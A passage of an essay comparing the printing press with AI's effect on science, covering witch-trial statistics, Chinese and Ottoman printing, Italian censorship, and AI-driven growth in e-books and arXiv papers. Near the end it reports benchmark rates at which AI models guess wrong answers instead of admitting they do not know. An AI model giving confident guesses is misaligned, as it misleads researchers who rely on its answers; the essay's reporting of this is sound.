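| Recent editions of the *Malleus* | 2.8 in ten years, compared with 1.1 | 30 percent higher |
| Number of direct trade links | One step above average | 27 percent higher |
| Links to well-connected cities | One step above average | About 12 times as high |
| Self-governing city | Compared with other cities | About 5 or 6 times as high |
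| Member of the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance | Compared with non-members | 82 percent lower |

The book's estimated effect is modest. If a quarter of the cities held a first trial at some point in 250 years, a city's chance of holding its first trial in any given decade was about 1 percent. A 30 percent increase would raise that to about 1.3 percent. Doten-Snitker and colleagues suspect the true effect was larger, because they know how many editions printers issued but not how many copies sold, or where.

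Trials elsewhere made a city's first trial more likely only if they took place nearby, and this association was stronger than the one with printing. The very large estimate for links to well-connected cities is consistent with this, although it is less reliable than it looks. The paper reports an increase of 1,182 percent, but its coefficient of 2.47 implies odds 11.8 times as high, an increase of 1,082 percent. The estimate also changes a great deal when the researchers leave out the other measures of a city's trade links.

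Rival explanations predicted trials less well, at least for cities. Unusual temperatures and rainfall did not predict trials, although some historians think people blamed witches for bad harvests. The evidence was mixed for rivalry between Catholics and Protestants, which other historians blame. Trials were more likely after decades with many religious battles, but less likely in cities close to the fighting. A third group blames weak governments, but the odds of a trial were several times higher in self-governing cities, which the researchers had expected to resist because they often had their own legal experts. Trials were less likely in Hanseatic cities, either because those cities resisted or perhaps because they were far from both the religious wars and the presses that printed the *Malleus*.

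### What the witch-trial figures leave open

It is harder to say whether the book caused any of this. Cities closer to a press that had printed the *Malleus* were no more likely to hold trials. The researchers reply that books travel well, which is true, but then their only evidence is the timing of editions and trials. In any given year, the number of recent editions is the same for all 553 cities, so comparing cities in the same year can't show whether those editions had an effect. The study has thousands of observations of cities but only about 25 decades of printing, and anything else that changed in those decades, such as the Reformation, could have influenced both the printers and the judges.

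Printers may also have responded to a demand for persecution that already existed. Doten-Snitker and colleagues address this by noting that only five of the nine cities that printed the book held any trials. That is decent evidence against local demand, but it does not rule out demand from further away, because printers sold their books at fairs to buyers from all over Europe. One of the large persecutions, at Wiesensteig in 1562 and 1563, began more than forty years after the first run of editions ended and twelve years before the second started, so the new editions followed the killing there.

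Individual cases are more convincing evidence of how the book could have influenced trials. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when considering charges against local residents, and authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the early 1580s. But the theory could also spread without a book. In 1484, three years before he published the book, Kramer helped to convict two women in Ravensburg, who were then executed. A chaplain who had worked with him there moved to nearby Isny and promoted a much larger hunt.

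The study also counts only the first trial in each city, so it cannot show whether the book made later persecutions bigger. It leaves out villages and small towns.

Whatever the cause, the worst harm came long after the book. The persecutions at Wiesensteig began 75 years after Kramer's first edition, those at Trier 94 years after, and those at Würzburg and Bamberg about 140 years after. Counted from 1500, the delays were 62 to 127 years, well within the range for the great changes in astronomy. The researchers also found no link between trials and new editions when they looked at only the previous five years. Someone judging the effects of the *Malleus* in 1520, after 14 editions, would have missed most of the damage.

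Printers also published books against the witch trials. The physician Johann Weyer's was printed in Basel in 1563, and the Jesuit Friedrich Spee's came out in 1631, while the trials in the region were at their height. Courts in parts of Europe kept executing people for witchcraft for more than a century after Spee's book.

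## Why printing had different effects in different places

Every large country in Western Europe had presses by 1500, so Western Europe alone cannot show whether the press was enough to make knowledge grow quickly. Other regions offer better tests. If printing was enough, any society with plenty of cheap printed books should eventually have had a similar burst of new science. China had printed books centuries before Europe did, and Italy took up the press early but later lost its lead in scholarship. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing until the eighteenth century, so their history is better evidence on whether the press was necessary.

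### Woodblocks and type in China

Chinese printers were using carved woodblocks by about 700. *The Book Worlds of East Asia and Europe, 1450–1850* (McDermott and Burke, 2015) describes the process. A scribe wrote out the text in ink on paper. A cutter rubbed the sheet onto a planed slab of wood, which left the characters in reverse, and then carved them in relief. A printer inked the block, laid paper on it, rubbed the paper instead of using a press, and peeled it off. A binder then folded the sheets and stitched them together.

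Printers in China also had movable type early, with ceramic type by the 1040s, four centuries before Gutenberg. They had wooden type by 1298 and bronze type by about 1490. They tried tin around 1300 but could not control the ink. But movable type never became the main printing method outside a few uses, such as family genealogies in one southern prefecture and an imperial project in the late eighteenth century.

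The Chinese script helps to explain why printers in China favoured carved blocks over movable type. A European printer needed many copies of a few dozen letters, while a Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters. Angeles (2016), in *The great divergence and the economics of printing*, argues that this made blocks the rational choice. Suppose that carving the block for a page costs 10 coins and setting the same page in type costs 2, a saving of 8 coins a page. A set of alphabetic type that costs 800 coins would pay for itself after 100 pages, but a set of Chinese type that costs 40,000 would take 5,000 pages. Reprinting favours blocks even more, because the old blocks are ready to use and the type has to be set again.

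Chinese publishers who used blocks could also avoid the unsold stock that ruined Sweynheym and Pannartz in Rome. They could print a small batch, store the blocks and print more when buyers appeared, even decades later. The scribe, cutter and printer did not have to work in the same place, and much of the work was done in the backs of houses, in temple grounds and in country villages. The Jesuit missionary Matteo Ricci, who lived in China around 1600, was struck by the "ridiculously low prices" of books there.

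Script does not fully explain why printing had different effects in different places. Korean printers were casting metal type before Gutenberg, and Korea had its own alphabet from the 1440s, but it had no boom in books comparable to Europe's. Korean scholars kept writing mostly in Chinese characters, however, which weakens the counterexample.

### Why historians reject the idea of stagnation

Chow (2004), in *Publishing, Culture, and Power in Early Modern China*, argues that woodblocks remained dominant in China because they had real economic advantages. He also argues that cheap books were widely available to a growing number of readers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that printers were using more movable type in the same period. He disputes the view that China's continued use of woodblocks was a failure to progress, a view that treats Gutenberg's press as the natural goal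 of printing.

Chinese books also changed who had authority. The government had long printed the Confucian classics for the examinations that led to official posts, and private scholars published fine editions for one another. Then commercial publishers found a market among examination candidates. According to *Publishing, Culture, and Power in Early Modern China*, this market made literary professionals famous enough to challenge the examiners' judgement. The effect was large, but it concerned access to texts and the right to interpret them. It is not evidence about the number of new findings, because the commentaries that candidates bought helped them master existing classics.

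In China's lower Yangzi delta, the centre of the book trade, printed books did not overtake manuscripts for good until around the sixteenth century, some eight hundred years after the first woodblocks. In Europe, this took a few decades.

Angeles reports that European book production reached far higher levels than China's. Europe probably did produce more, but the size of the gap is hard to measure. Historians estimate European output using a typical print run, and there was no typical run for a set of Chinese woodblocks that printed small batches over fifty years. Medieval.eu's *Medieval Manuscripts and Printed Books from China and Europe ca. 581–1840* describes a comparison by the historian Ting Xu, who thinks that education and skills grew more slowly in China because of centralised censorship. The censors did not catch everything, though, and a copy of a banned work by the Ming writer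 Li Zhi, who called it a book for burning, still exists.

### The late start of Arabic-script printing

Some of the Ottoman sultans' subjects took up the press quickly. Jewish refugees from Spain and Portugal opened a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493. Armenians had their own press by 1567, and Greeks had theirs by 1627. But nobody in the empire's Arabic-speaking lands printed a book with Arabic type until 1706, when a Christian deacon in Aleppo produced a psalter. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script.

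Little printing followed his permission. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* counts 24 titles and about 13,000 copies in Istanbul between 1727 and 1800. Sweynheym and Pannartz alone had printed nearly that many copies in about six years. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin's *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010) gives a total of 33 books for the century.

Nobody has found the decrees that, according to many histories, kept the Ottomans from printing. Sultan Bayezid II supposedly outlawed printing in Arabic script in 1485, and his son Selim I supposedly renewed the order in 1515, with death as the penalty. Ayalon cites a historian who traced the story to André Thevet, a sixteenth-century French traveller who seems to have repeated rumours. Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023) quotes the historian Kathryn Schwartz, who argues that European scholars came to believe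 in the ban because they were looking for something wrong with the Ottomans. She also objects to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because people who ask this assume that print would have transformed Ottoman society as it had transformed Europe.

The evidence seems weak for another old explanation, that scribes resisted the press to protect their living. An Italian visitor in the 1680s reported 80,000 copyists in Istanbul, enough for a powerful lobby. Ayalon points out that the city had perhaps 200,000 to 250,000 adult men, so about one in three would have copied books for a living. The copyists may not have had a guild, and the scribes' guild in Paris delayed the press by only twenty years.

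### Rulers, religion and revenue

Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans restricted printing because they relied on religious scholars, who told the public that the sultan was entitled to rule and to collect taxes. These scholars taught largely by word of mouth, and a student earned the right to pass on a text by reading it aloud to a teacher. If people could learn religion from cheap books, the scholars would lose influence and the sultan would find taxes harder to collect.

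Suppose a ruler collects 20 percent of an economy worth 1,000, which gives him 200. Printing raises the economy to 1,050, but people become less willing to pay. If the ruler can now collect only 18 percent, his revenue falls to 189 and he is better off without the press. If he can still collect 19.5 percent, his revenue rises to about 205.

In the researchers' formula, revenue is proportional to θ multiplied by *e* to the power γθ. Here θ is how productively the ruler lets people use the technology, starting at 1 for a complete ban, and γ is the technology's effect on his legitimacy. When γ is negative, revenue peaks where θ equals −1/γ. The ruler therefore maximizes revenue by allowing uses up to a θ of 2 if γ is −0.5, or up to 1.25 if γ is −0.8. If γ is −1 or lower, he maximizes it by banning the technology.

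This would explain several things that simple religious conservatism does not. The sultans let Jews and Armenians print in their own scripts, which did not threaten Muslim scholars. The sultans also adopted firearms within decades, because guns strengthened the army and the tax collectors. In Western Europe, kings had begun to depend less on the Church well before Gutenberg, universities were already producing books outside its control, and a printer expelled by one ruler could move to another's territory.

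Nobody can measure γ for a fifteenth-century sultan, so the formula makes the argument precise without testing it. The theory also assumes that the sultans restricted printing. Coşgel and colleagues accept that the two decrees are doubtful, but they note that Ahmed's edict promised to unveil printing "like a bride", as if somebody had been hiding it. This is thin evidence, since the phrase may just be ornate court prose. Their better evidence is that Ottoman presses produced no Arabic-script books during two centuries when Hebrew and Armenian printers worked in the same city.

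*Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars helped to run the new press. The ruling that approved Müteferrika's venture appointed three judges to check the accuracy of his books, senior judges revived the press after his death, and a professor of religious law became the first director of its successor in 1797. But all of this happened after the sultan had given permission, so it does not show what scholars thought in 1500. Coşgel and colleagues also argue that by the eighteenth century religious scholars had lost much of their influence to local notables.

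### Weak demand

The decades after 1727 are the best test of these explanations, because the sultan had allowed printing, many scholars were cooperating and the machinery was in place. Output still stayed tiny, which a ban cannot explain, so weak demand is more plausible. Historians usually put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 percent as late as 1800. Ayalon objects that most Europeans were also poor and illiterate when the press arrived, but Western Europe's literacy rate in 1500 was probably several times higher. He suggests that Muslim societies had less use for printed texts because people valued recitation and spoken testimony more.

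Besides the problem of demand, Müteferrika faced a restriction on what he could print. He could not publish books on Islamic law or theology, and religious books made up about 45 percent of Europe's early output. A European printer who had to leave out religion would have struggled too. The government lifted the restriction in 1802, but the trade grew quickly only after 1831, when six new presses published 278 books in a decade. Only 22 percent of those books were religious, so new schools and official newspapers probably mattered more than the end of the restriction.

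Low literacy could also have resulted from having so few books. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development*, a summary of research on Central and Eastern Europe, notes that Ottoman lands had far fewer presses in 1700 and links the delay in printing to lower levels of education. The researchers conclude that the press was necessary but not sufficient.

### Censorship and scholarship in Italy

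Italy had presses, readers and famous universities, which makes its later decline harder to explain. In 1515 Pope Leo X banned publishing any book without the Church's approval, as Brookings recounts, and in 1559 Paul IV issued the first Roman list of prohibited books, the Index. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) tried to estimate the harm this censorship did. They gathered the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, looked up each person's publications in the library catalogue WorldCat, and checked who was on the Index. The table shows the median scholar's publications in Italy and in other parts of Europe.

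| Region | 1400–69 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–79 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 8 | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 5 | 25 | 63 | 57 | 81 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| All Europe | 27 | 53 | 61 | 59 | 51 |

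These numbers are high because they count every edition, including those published after the author's death. They therefore measure lasting reputation as much as productivity, and they do not count discoveries. Blasutto and de la Croix date Italy's reversal to 1540–1609, when censorship began. In their figures, though, the reversal seems to come slightly later, since the median Italian was still ahead of the median European during that period and fell behind only after 1610.

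The paper uses a model to examine whether the Index caused the fall that followed it, since the timing alone does not prove that it did. In the model, each generation of authors learns from the books the last one left and chooses between safe subjects and nonconformist ones, which might offend the Church. Censors remove some of the nonconformist books, which leaves later authors with fewer good books to learn from and more reason to choose a safe subject. The model fits the Italian data best if censors suppressed 18 percent of nonconformist books. This was enough to cut the share of nonconformist authors from 52 percent in 1470–1550 to 29 percent in 1680–1750.

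They conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher. The Italian median in the last period was 27 publications, which has a natural logarithm of about 3.3. Raising that by 43 percent gives 4.7, which corresponds to about 111 publications, or four times as many. If Italian incomes had stayed level after 1470 instead of falling by about a fifth, the average logarithm would have been only 12 percent higher.

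A fourfold effect seems very large for a policy that removed fewer than one in five of the risky books, and the estimate depends on the model being right about how authors learn. Blasutto and de la Croix also found that Italy fell behind in every field they could identify, which they use to show that the decline did not come from a shift between subjects. But if censorship were the main cause, one might expect the steepest falls in the subjects the Church watched most closely. War, plague and the loss of trade to Atlantic ports could have hurt every field at once.

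Two other studies they cite, one of printed books and one of publishers in Venice, also found that censorship reduced publishing, so it probably caused some of the damage. The table is consistent with that. Spain, which had a strict Inquisition, declined even further than Italy despite its Atlantic trade, while Britain and Scandinavia, where Rome had little power, rose. France was mostly Catholic and falls in between.

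Censors did not have to kill scientists to have this effect. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's summary of its interview with Ada Palmer, the Inquisition executed only one person for doing science. Inquisitors in Rome very likely ran the largest and best-funded experimental laboratory in seventeenth-century Europe. But Blasutto and de la Croix argue that an author who is in no danger can still lose readers, and a cautious student can still pick another subject.

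### Letters, academies and journals

Scholars also needed ways to check one another's work and to agree on who deserved credit. In 1610 Galileo wanted to claim a discovery about Saturn before he was ready to explain it, so he sent out a scrambled sentence that he could decode later. Kepler decoded it incorrectly and thought Galileo had found two moons of Mars.

Letters were the oldest way to share results. The friar Marin Mersenne passed problems and answers between mathematicians across Europe from his room in Paris until his death in 1648. Academies let members watch an experiment together and vouch for what they saw. In 1665 the *Journal des sçavans* began in Paris, and two months later Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society in London, started the *Philosophical Transactions*. Journals published findings with a name and a date, and objections came back quickly. When Newton published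 his theory of colours in the *Transactions* in 1672, critics in several countries wrote in, and Oldenburg printed Newton's replies.

The journals depended on printing, but scholars had exchanged letters long before Gutenberg, and an academy needed little more than a room and a patron. Printing helped letter-writers and academies by giving people in different cities the same books to argue about. However, presses had been common for 165 years before the first journals appeared, so other causes, such as better postal services and rulers willing to pay for science, must account for much of the timing.

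Japan's government organised an exchange of information for its own reasons. From 1641 it required Dutch merchants to report each year on world events in return for the right to trade. McDermott and Burke judge that this left Japan's rulers better informed about most foreign affairs than the Chinese court, even though China had cheap books.

Italians were founding academies by 1525, well over a century before the Royal Society was founded. In Blasutto and de la Croix's data, the academies held up better than the universities but did not prevent Italy's overall decline.

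### Too few regions, too many differences

China is strong evidence that printing alone was not sufficient to produce the effects it had in Europe. Woodblocks were a different technology from the European press, but they also produced cheap, identical copies, and a publisher could reprint from them without setting the text again and adding new mistakes. Chinese readers therefore had texts that were more stable from one printing to the next than European readers did, which counts against the view that this stability, or fixity, was what mattered most.

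Finding out what else was needed is much harder. China differed from Western Europe in its script, examinations, religions and single central government, and if we compare only these two regions, each difference explains the contrast equally well. Comparing more regions rules out some of the simplest answers. The Ottoman script had about thirty letters, so a huge character set cannot have held back the Ottomans. Italy had many competing states but lost its lead anyway. But a combination of factors could still explain the differences between regions, and four or five regions are far too few to test every combination.

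Comparisons within one region are more informative because fewer other conditions differ. Two examples are Italy before and after 1559, and Hebrew versus Turkish printing in Istanbul. The press seems to have helped most where people already had a use for what they read, and the growth of European ports with early presses fits this pattern.

Schwartz's objection applies to forecasters as well as to historians. People compare AI with the press in Western Europe because science changed so much there afterwards. A forecaster who leaves out the places where science changed less after printing arrived has chosen the case by its result, and may overestimate how fast AI will expand knowledge.

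## AI's effect on the volume and reliability of research so far

AI reached scientists much faster than the press reached European cities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A global survey cited in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) found that 37 percent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2024 and 58 percent did in 2025, about three years after the release. Printers took about fifty years to set up in 205 cities, roughly one in nine of those in Dittmar's database.

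Later surveys agree that most scientists use AI but differ on how often. In a poll by the journal Nature, reported by BizPac Review (2026) in June, 25 percent of scientists used AI for research every day, 26 percent every week and 15 percent every month, while 34 percent never did. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found that nearly half used AI daily. The study recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Outside science, more than a billion people now use AI, about one person in eight.

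However, Dittmar counted cities that produced printed books, whereas the surveys count people who use AI. The share of scholars who had read a printed book would be a better match for the surveys. That share probably passed one half long before half of Europe's cities had a press, since one Venetian printer could supply readers in thirty ports. The closest match for a city with a press would be a place where somebody trains advanced AI models, and there are still very few of those.

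Scientists could also adopt AI more easily than early printers could adopt the press, because they already had computers and internet connections. Early printers had to spend several years' wages on equipment and find a former apprentice of Gutenberg. A forecaster could also measure the lag from 2012 instead of 2022, which would make it about thirteen years. Between those dates, the number of papers that used AI quadrupled across 20 fields, mostly through older kinds of machine learning.

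Even daily use may not change the research itself much. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98 percent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan for researchers, so one would expect them to be optimistic.

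### Three times as many books

The clearest evidence of AI's effect on the volume of text comes from books. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), counted new English-language e-books on Amazon. Authors and publishers released about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. They released nine times as many travel books in the busiest months of 2025 as in the busiest months of 2022, and roughly twice as many books on science and mathematics.

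The two economists ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 of these books through a program that detects AI-written text. They counted a book as an AI book unless the program judged the whole preview to be human-written. The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30 percent in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025. A rough check gives a similar share. If people would have published 100,000 books a month without AI, then 200,000 of the 300,000 monthly books, or 67 percent, were extra.

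The surge does not show up in official records. Shops and libraries identify books by ISBN, but many people who publish their own e-books never get one, and the number issued fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. Historians of early print have the same problem, because pamphlets and price lists seldom appear in library catalogues.

Reimers and Waldfogel defined a book's quality as its appeal to buyers and measured it by the number of people who had rated the book on Amazon. Because older books had had more time to collect ratings, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many each book would have six years after release. AI books got about 61 percent fewer ratings than human-written books published in the same category and month. As AI books became more common, the average quality of new releases fell.

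Readers can be better off even when the average falls. Suppose that authors publish four travel guides one month, with 100, 60, 20 and 20 readers, an average of 50. With AI, other people publish eight more guides. One attracts 40 readers, one attracts 30 and the other six attract two each. The average falls to 23.5. But the two best guides are still there, and the third-best now has 40 readers instead of 20. Somebody who wants a third guide has a better choice and can ignore the six bad ones.

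The real data follow this pattern. AI has given readers more decent books, but the best books have not improved. The economists ranked the books released in each category and month, then checked whether the book at a given rank, such as the 500th-best, got better as the number of releases grew. In the first version of the paper, summarised in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), books outside the top 100 improved, while those in the top 100 did not. In the revision of May 2026, the improvement begins only outside the top 200.

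Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus (the value readers get from books beyond what they pay) by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025, which are small gains for a threefold increase in titles. The gain for 2025 could be as low as 3 percent or as high as 10 percent under other assumptions about how easily one book replaces another.

The method also could not have found a loss to readers, because it compares all the new books with the human-written ones alone, and in the economists' model an extra book never makes a reader worse off. The model leaves out the money a reader loses by buying a bad guide and the time a reader spends avoiding one. There is no sign so far that AI has harmed readers by driving human authors out of the market. Authors who were publishing before 2023 have released more books since then.

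Much of the quality gap between AI books and human ones arises because new authors and those with few readers used AI most. When the economists compared books by the same author, the gap was just over a third as large, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The early fall in average quality may therefore be a poor guide to how the same tools will affect experienced authors' work.

### Papers on arXiv

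Research papers are closer than travel guides to what forecasters want to measure. arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, which are papers that authors share before formal peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that authors submitted 9,869 papers to arXiv in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

Submissions therefore took eight years to double and then only two years to nearly double again. The yearly growth rate was 9.6 percent in the first period and 40 percent in the second. (Dividing 0.69 by the recent doubling time of 2.06 years gives 34 percent. That shortcut gives a continuous rate, and 34 percent compounds to 40 percent over a full year. At print's growth rates of 1 or 2 percent, the two figures are almost the same.)

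If the earlier rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. It received 63 percent more than that. Boboris says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase, though some of the extra papers may come from people who used to publish elsewhere. Submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in the same two years (Avasthi 2026), so part of the increase is research about AI itself.

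Volunteers check submissions before arXiv releases them, and the September papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Moderators were also seeing more thin, narrow papers. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its procedures.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4 percent more than in September. Growth of 40 percent a year would have added about 3 percent in a month. One month is too short a period to judge the cap, but the cap may never have much effect. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of a large team can take turns submitting. Most scientists probably submitted fewer than two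 papers a month even before the cap.

Avasthi objects to the cap for a different reason, arguing that it ties the pace of published science to the spare time of arXiv's volunteers. A scientist who leaves AI agents running analyses overnight can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. The cap delays real findings if the extra papers are good and saves readers time if most of them add little, but the number of submissions doesn't measure their quality.

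arXiv's 40 percent is also not directly comparable with the growth of printed books, which was about 2.5 percent a year between the fifteenth century and the sixteenth. The print figure counts every copy, including copies of old books, whereas arXiv counts each paper once, no matter how many people download it. The growth in new book titles would be a fairer comparison.

The arXiv figure also covers two years of a boom on a single website, while the print figure averages growth over a century. Print output must have grown by more than 40 percent in some of its first years, since the second workshop to open could have doubled it.

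### More papers per scientist, fewer topics

Natural scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These figures come from 41.3 million papers analyzed in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature later accepted for publication.

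*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* stresses that these are differences between groups of people and do not show that AI caused them. A rich laboratory with several programmers would probably have taken up AI early, and it would have published more than a poor one even without AI. The data also span several eras of AI, so many of the users were not working with chatbots. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), whom Reimers and Waldfogel cite, studied language models in particular and found that academics who adopted them produced substantially more working papers.

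Across the 41.3 million papers, research using AI also covers a narrower range of topics. AI works best where data is plentiful, so researchers who use it tend to work in the same well-studied areas. The papers that follow up on their research also build on one another less, which suggests that AI has done more to automate established fields than to open new ones.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to contradict this, linking AI use to papers that are more novel and more cited. The results depend heavily on how scientists used AI. Those who adapted it to the problems of their own field did especially well on new subject matter and citations.

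Both results could be right, because one describes single papers and the other describes whole fields. Suppose ten geologists each study a different mountain range in the usual way. They then all switch to the range with the best satellite data, and each uses AI to combine those data with something nobody has tried before. Each new paper would be more novel than their earlier ones, but none of the ten would still be studying the other nine ranges.

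Neither study can measure all of scientists' AI use, because asking a chatbot to tidy up a draft or suggest a topic may leave no trace in the published paper.

### Can output rise without progress?

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scientists were publishing more without making faster progress long before chatbots. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015. Yet scientists surveyed about Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. The share of Nobel-winning discoveries that were less than twenty years old when the prize was awarded fell from about 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent by 2015, either because big discoveries had become rarer or because people took longer to recognise them.

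The two computer scientists suspect that the number of papers is part of the problem. A scientist who can read 200 papers a year will see one in ten if the field publishes 2,000, but only one in a hundred if it publishes 20,000. In the larger field it is safer to read what everyone else already cites, so an unusual paper is less likely to be read, and its author learns to write a more ordinary one next time.

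Universities add to this pressure by hiring and promoting people partly by how many papers they publish. AI reduces the work of producing a paper, so scientists who don't use it may fall behind colleagues who do. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student whom BizPac Review quotes from Nature's report, felt that researchers had no choice but to adopt some AI tools to keep up. Although two-thirds of the respondents to Nature's poll used AI, 23 percent thought it was having a positive effect on research and 31 percent thought the effect was negative.

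Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI could keep bad theories alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements well by adding epicycles, small extra circles on each planet's path. According to the essay, the Sun-centred theory was about equally accurate, and astronomers adopted it because it was simpler. A machine-learning model can make excellent predictions without anyone understanding why they work.

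The historical record is more complicated. Copernicus also needed epicycles, and the tables Reinhold based on his work were more accurate than the older ones. But Reinhold's case supports the essay's main point, because he improved the predictions without accepting the theory behind them.

One strong objection to the essay, raised by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a copy appeared, is that it discusses systems much like those of mid-2025, whereas the AI executives it criticises were predicting what very different future systems would do. The objection has become stronger since then, because AI systems have now proved several famous open conjectures, and such proofs are new findings however many papers people write about them.

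Another reply is that the evidence of a slowdown is weak. Under one measure the essay relies on, a paper is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was based on. By this measure AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize, was not disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and admit that researchers are far from agreeing on what causes the slowdown. If the number of breakthroughs has stayed level while papers have multiplied, each paper yields less on average, but that doesn't show that the extra papers prevented any breakthroughs.

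AI might also relieve the shortage of attention. The academics in Liao and colleagues' study already use it heavily for reading, and a program that can sift through all 20,000 papers might find the unusual one that a busy scientist would miss. A lot depends on what the program recommends, though. Narayanan and Kapoor think older search tools, such as Google Scholar, have made it harder for new ideas to get noticed. Some groups are also using AI to look for mistakes in published work.

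The essay gives good reasons not to treat arXiv's growth as growth in knowledge. Its reasons for expecting AI to slow science down are weaker, particularly for fields where AI now produces results that people can check.

### Seven hours a week

Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research. A scientist who now finishes forty hours of work in thirty-three could use the seven hours saved to do about 21 percent more.

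This is far less than the 63 percent by which arXiv submissions exceeded their earlier trend. The comparison is rough because the two figures describe different people, but it suggests that a general saving of time cannot explain the whole surge. Some authors must be producing many more papers, or people have started submitting papers for the first time, or the typical paper now takes less work.

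The seven hours are also the scientists' own estimate, and some of that time goes to checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter, or over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

AI has sped up some stages of research much more than others. About 44 percent of the scientists said that in the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. Their backlogs of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 percent and shrunk for about 25 percent.

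A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even while it produces more results. Suppose a team thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test all ten. With AI it thinks of twenty and, because the analysis is quicker, can test eleven. The team produces 10 percent more results, but its backlog grows by nine hypotheses a month and reaches 108 after a year. The extra hypotheses achieve little if the team cannot tell good ones from bad, but if AI can help it pick the best, the eleven it tests may be better than the ten it tested before.

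Sweynheym and Pannartz had a similar problem with their unsold books in Rome, and printers overcame it only once there was a book trade to distribute their work. Laboratories may likewise need more equipment, technicians and automated experiments before the time AI saves at the desk leads to many more findings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that experiments to confirm AI's results remain slow and expensive, so advances in AI do not automatically become advances in science.

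Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in an interview for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the tasks AI may still do poorly continue to hold back discovery. The scientists also told his team that they were leaning towards safer questions, which agrees with the narrowing found in published papers, though they reported gaining more ideas from other fields.

### How often models guess

AI models sometimes guess when they cannot answer a question correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often this happens. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gives rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's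 Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either answered wrongly or declined to answer. Because questions the model got right are excluded, Astra's rate does not mean that 59 percent of its answers are wrong.

A model with a high rate can therefore make fewer mistakes than one with a low rate. Suppose two models each get 100 questions. The first answers 90 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other ten, so its rate is 60 percent. The second answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on twelve of the other sixty, so its rate is only 20 percent even though it made twice as many mistakes.

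The rate matters most to people who ask about things few others know, as researchers often do. A scientist at the edge of a field will ask many questions that the model cannot answer, and will want "I don't know" instead of a guess. A historian who asks about the Treaty of Westphalia is much less likely to get a guess than one who asks which notary witnessed a contract in Mainz in 1455.

### Invented citations and other mistakes in print

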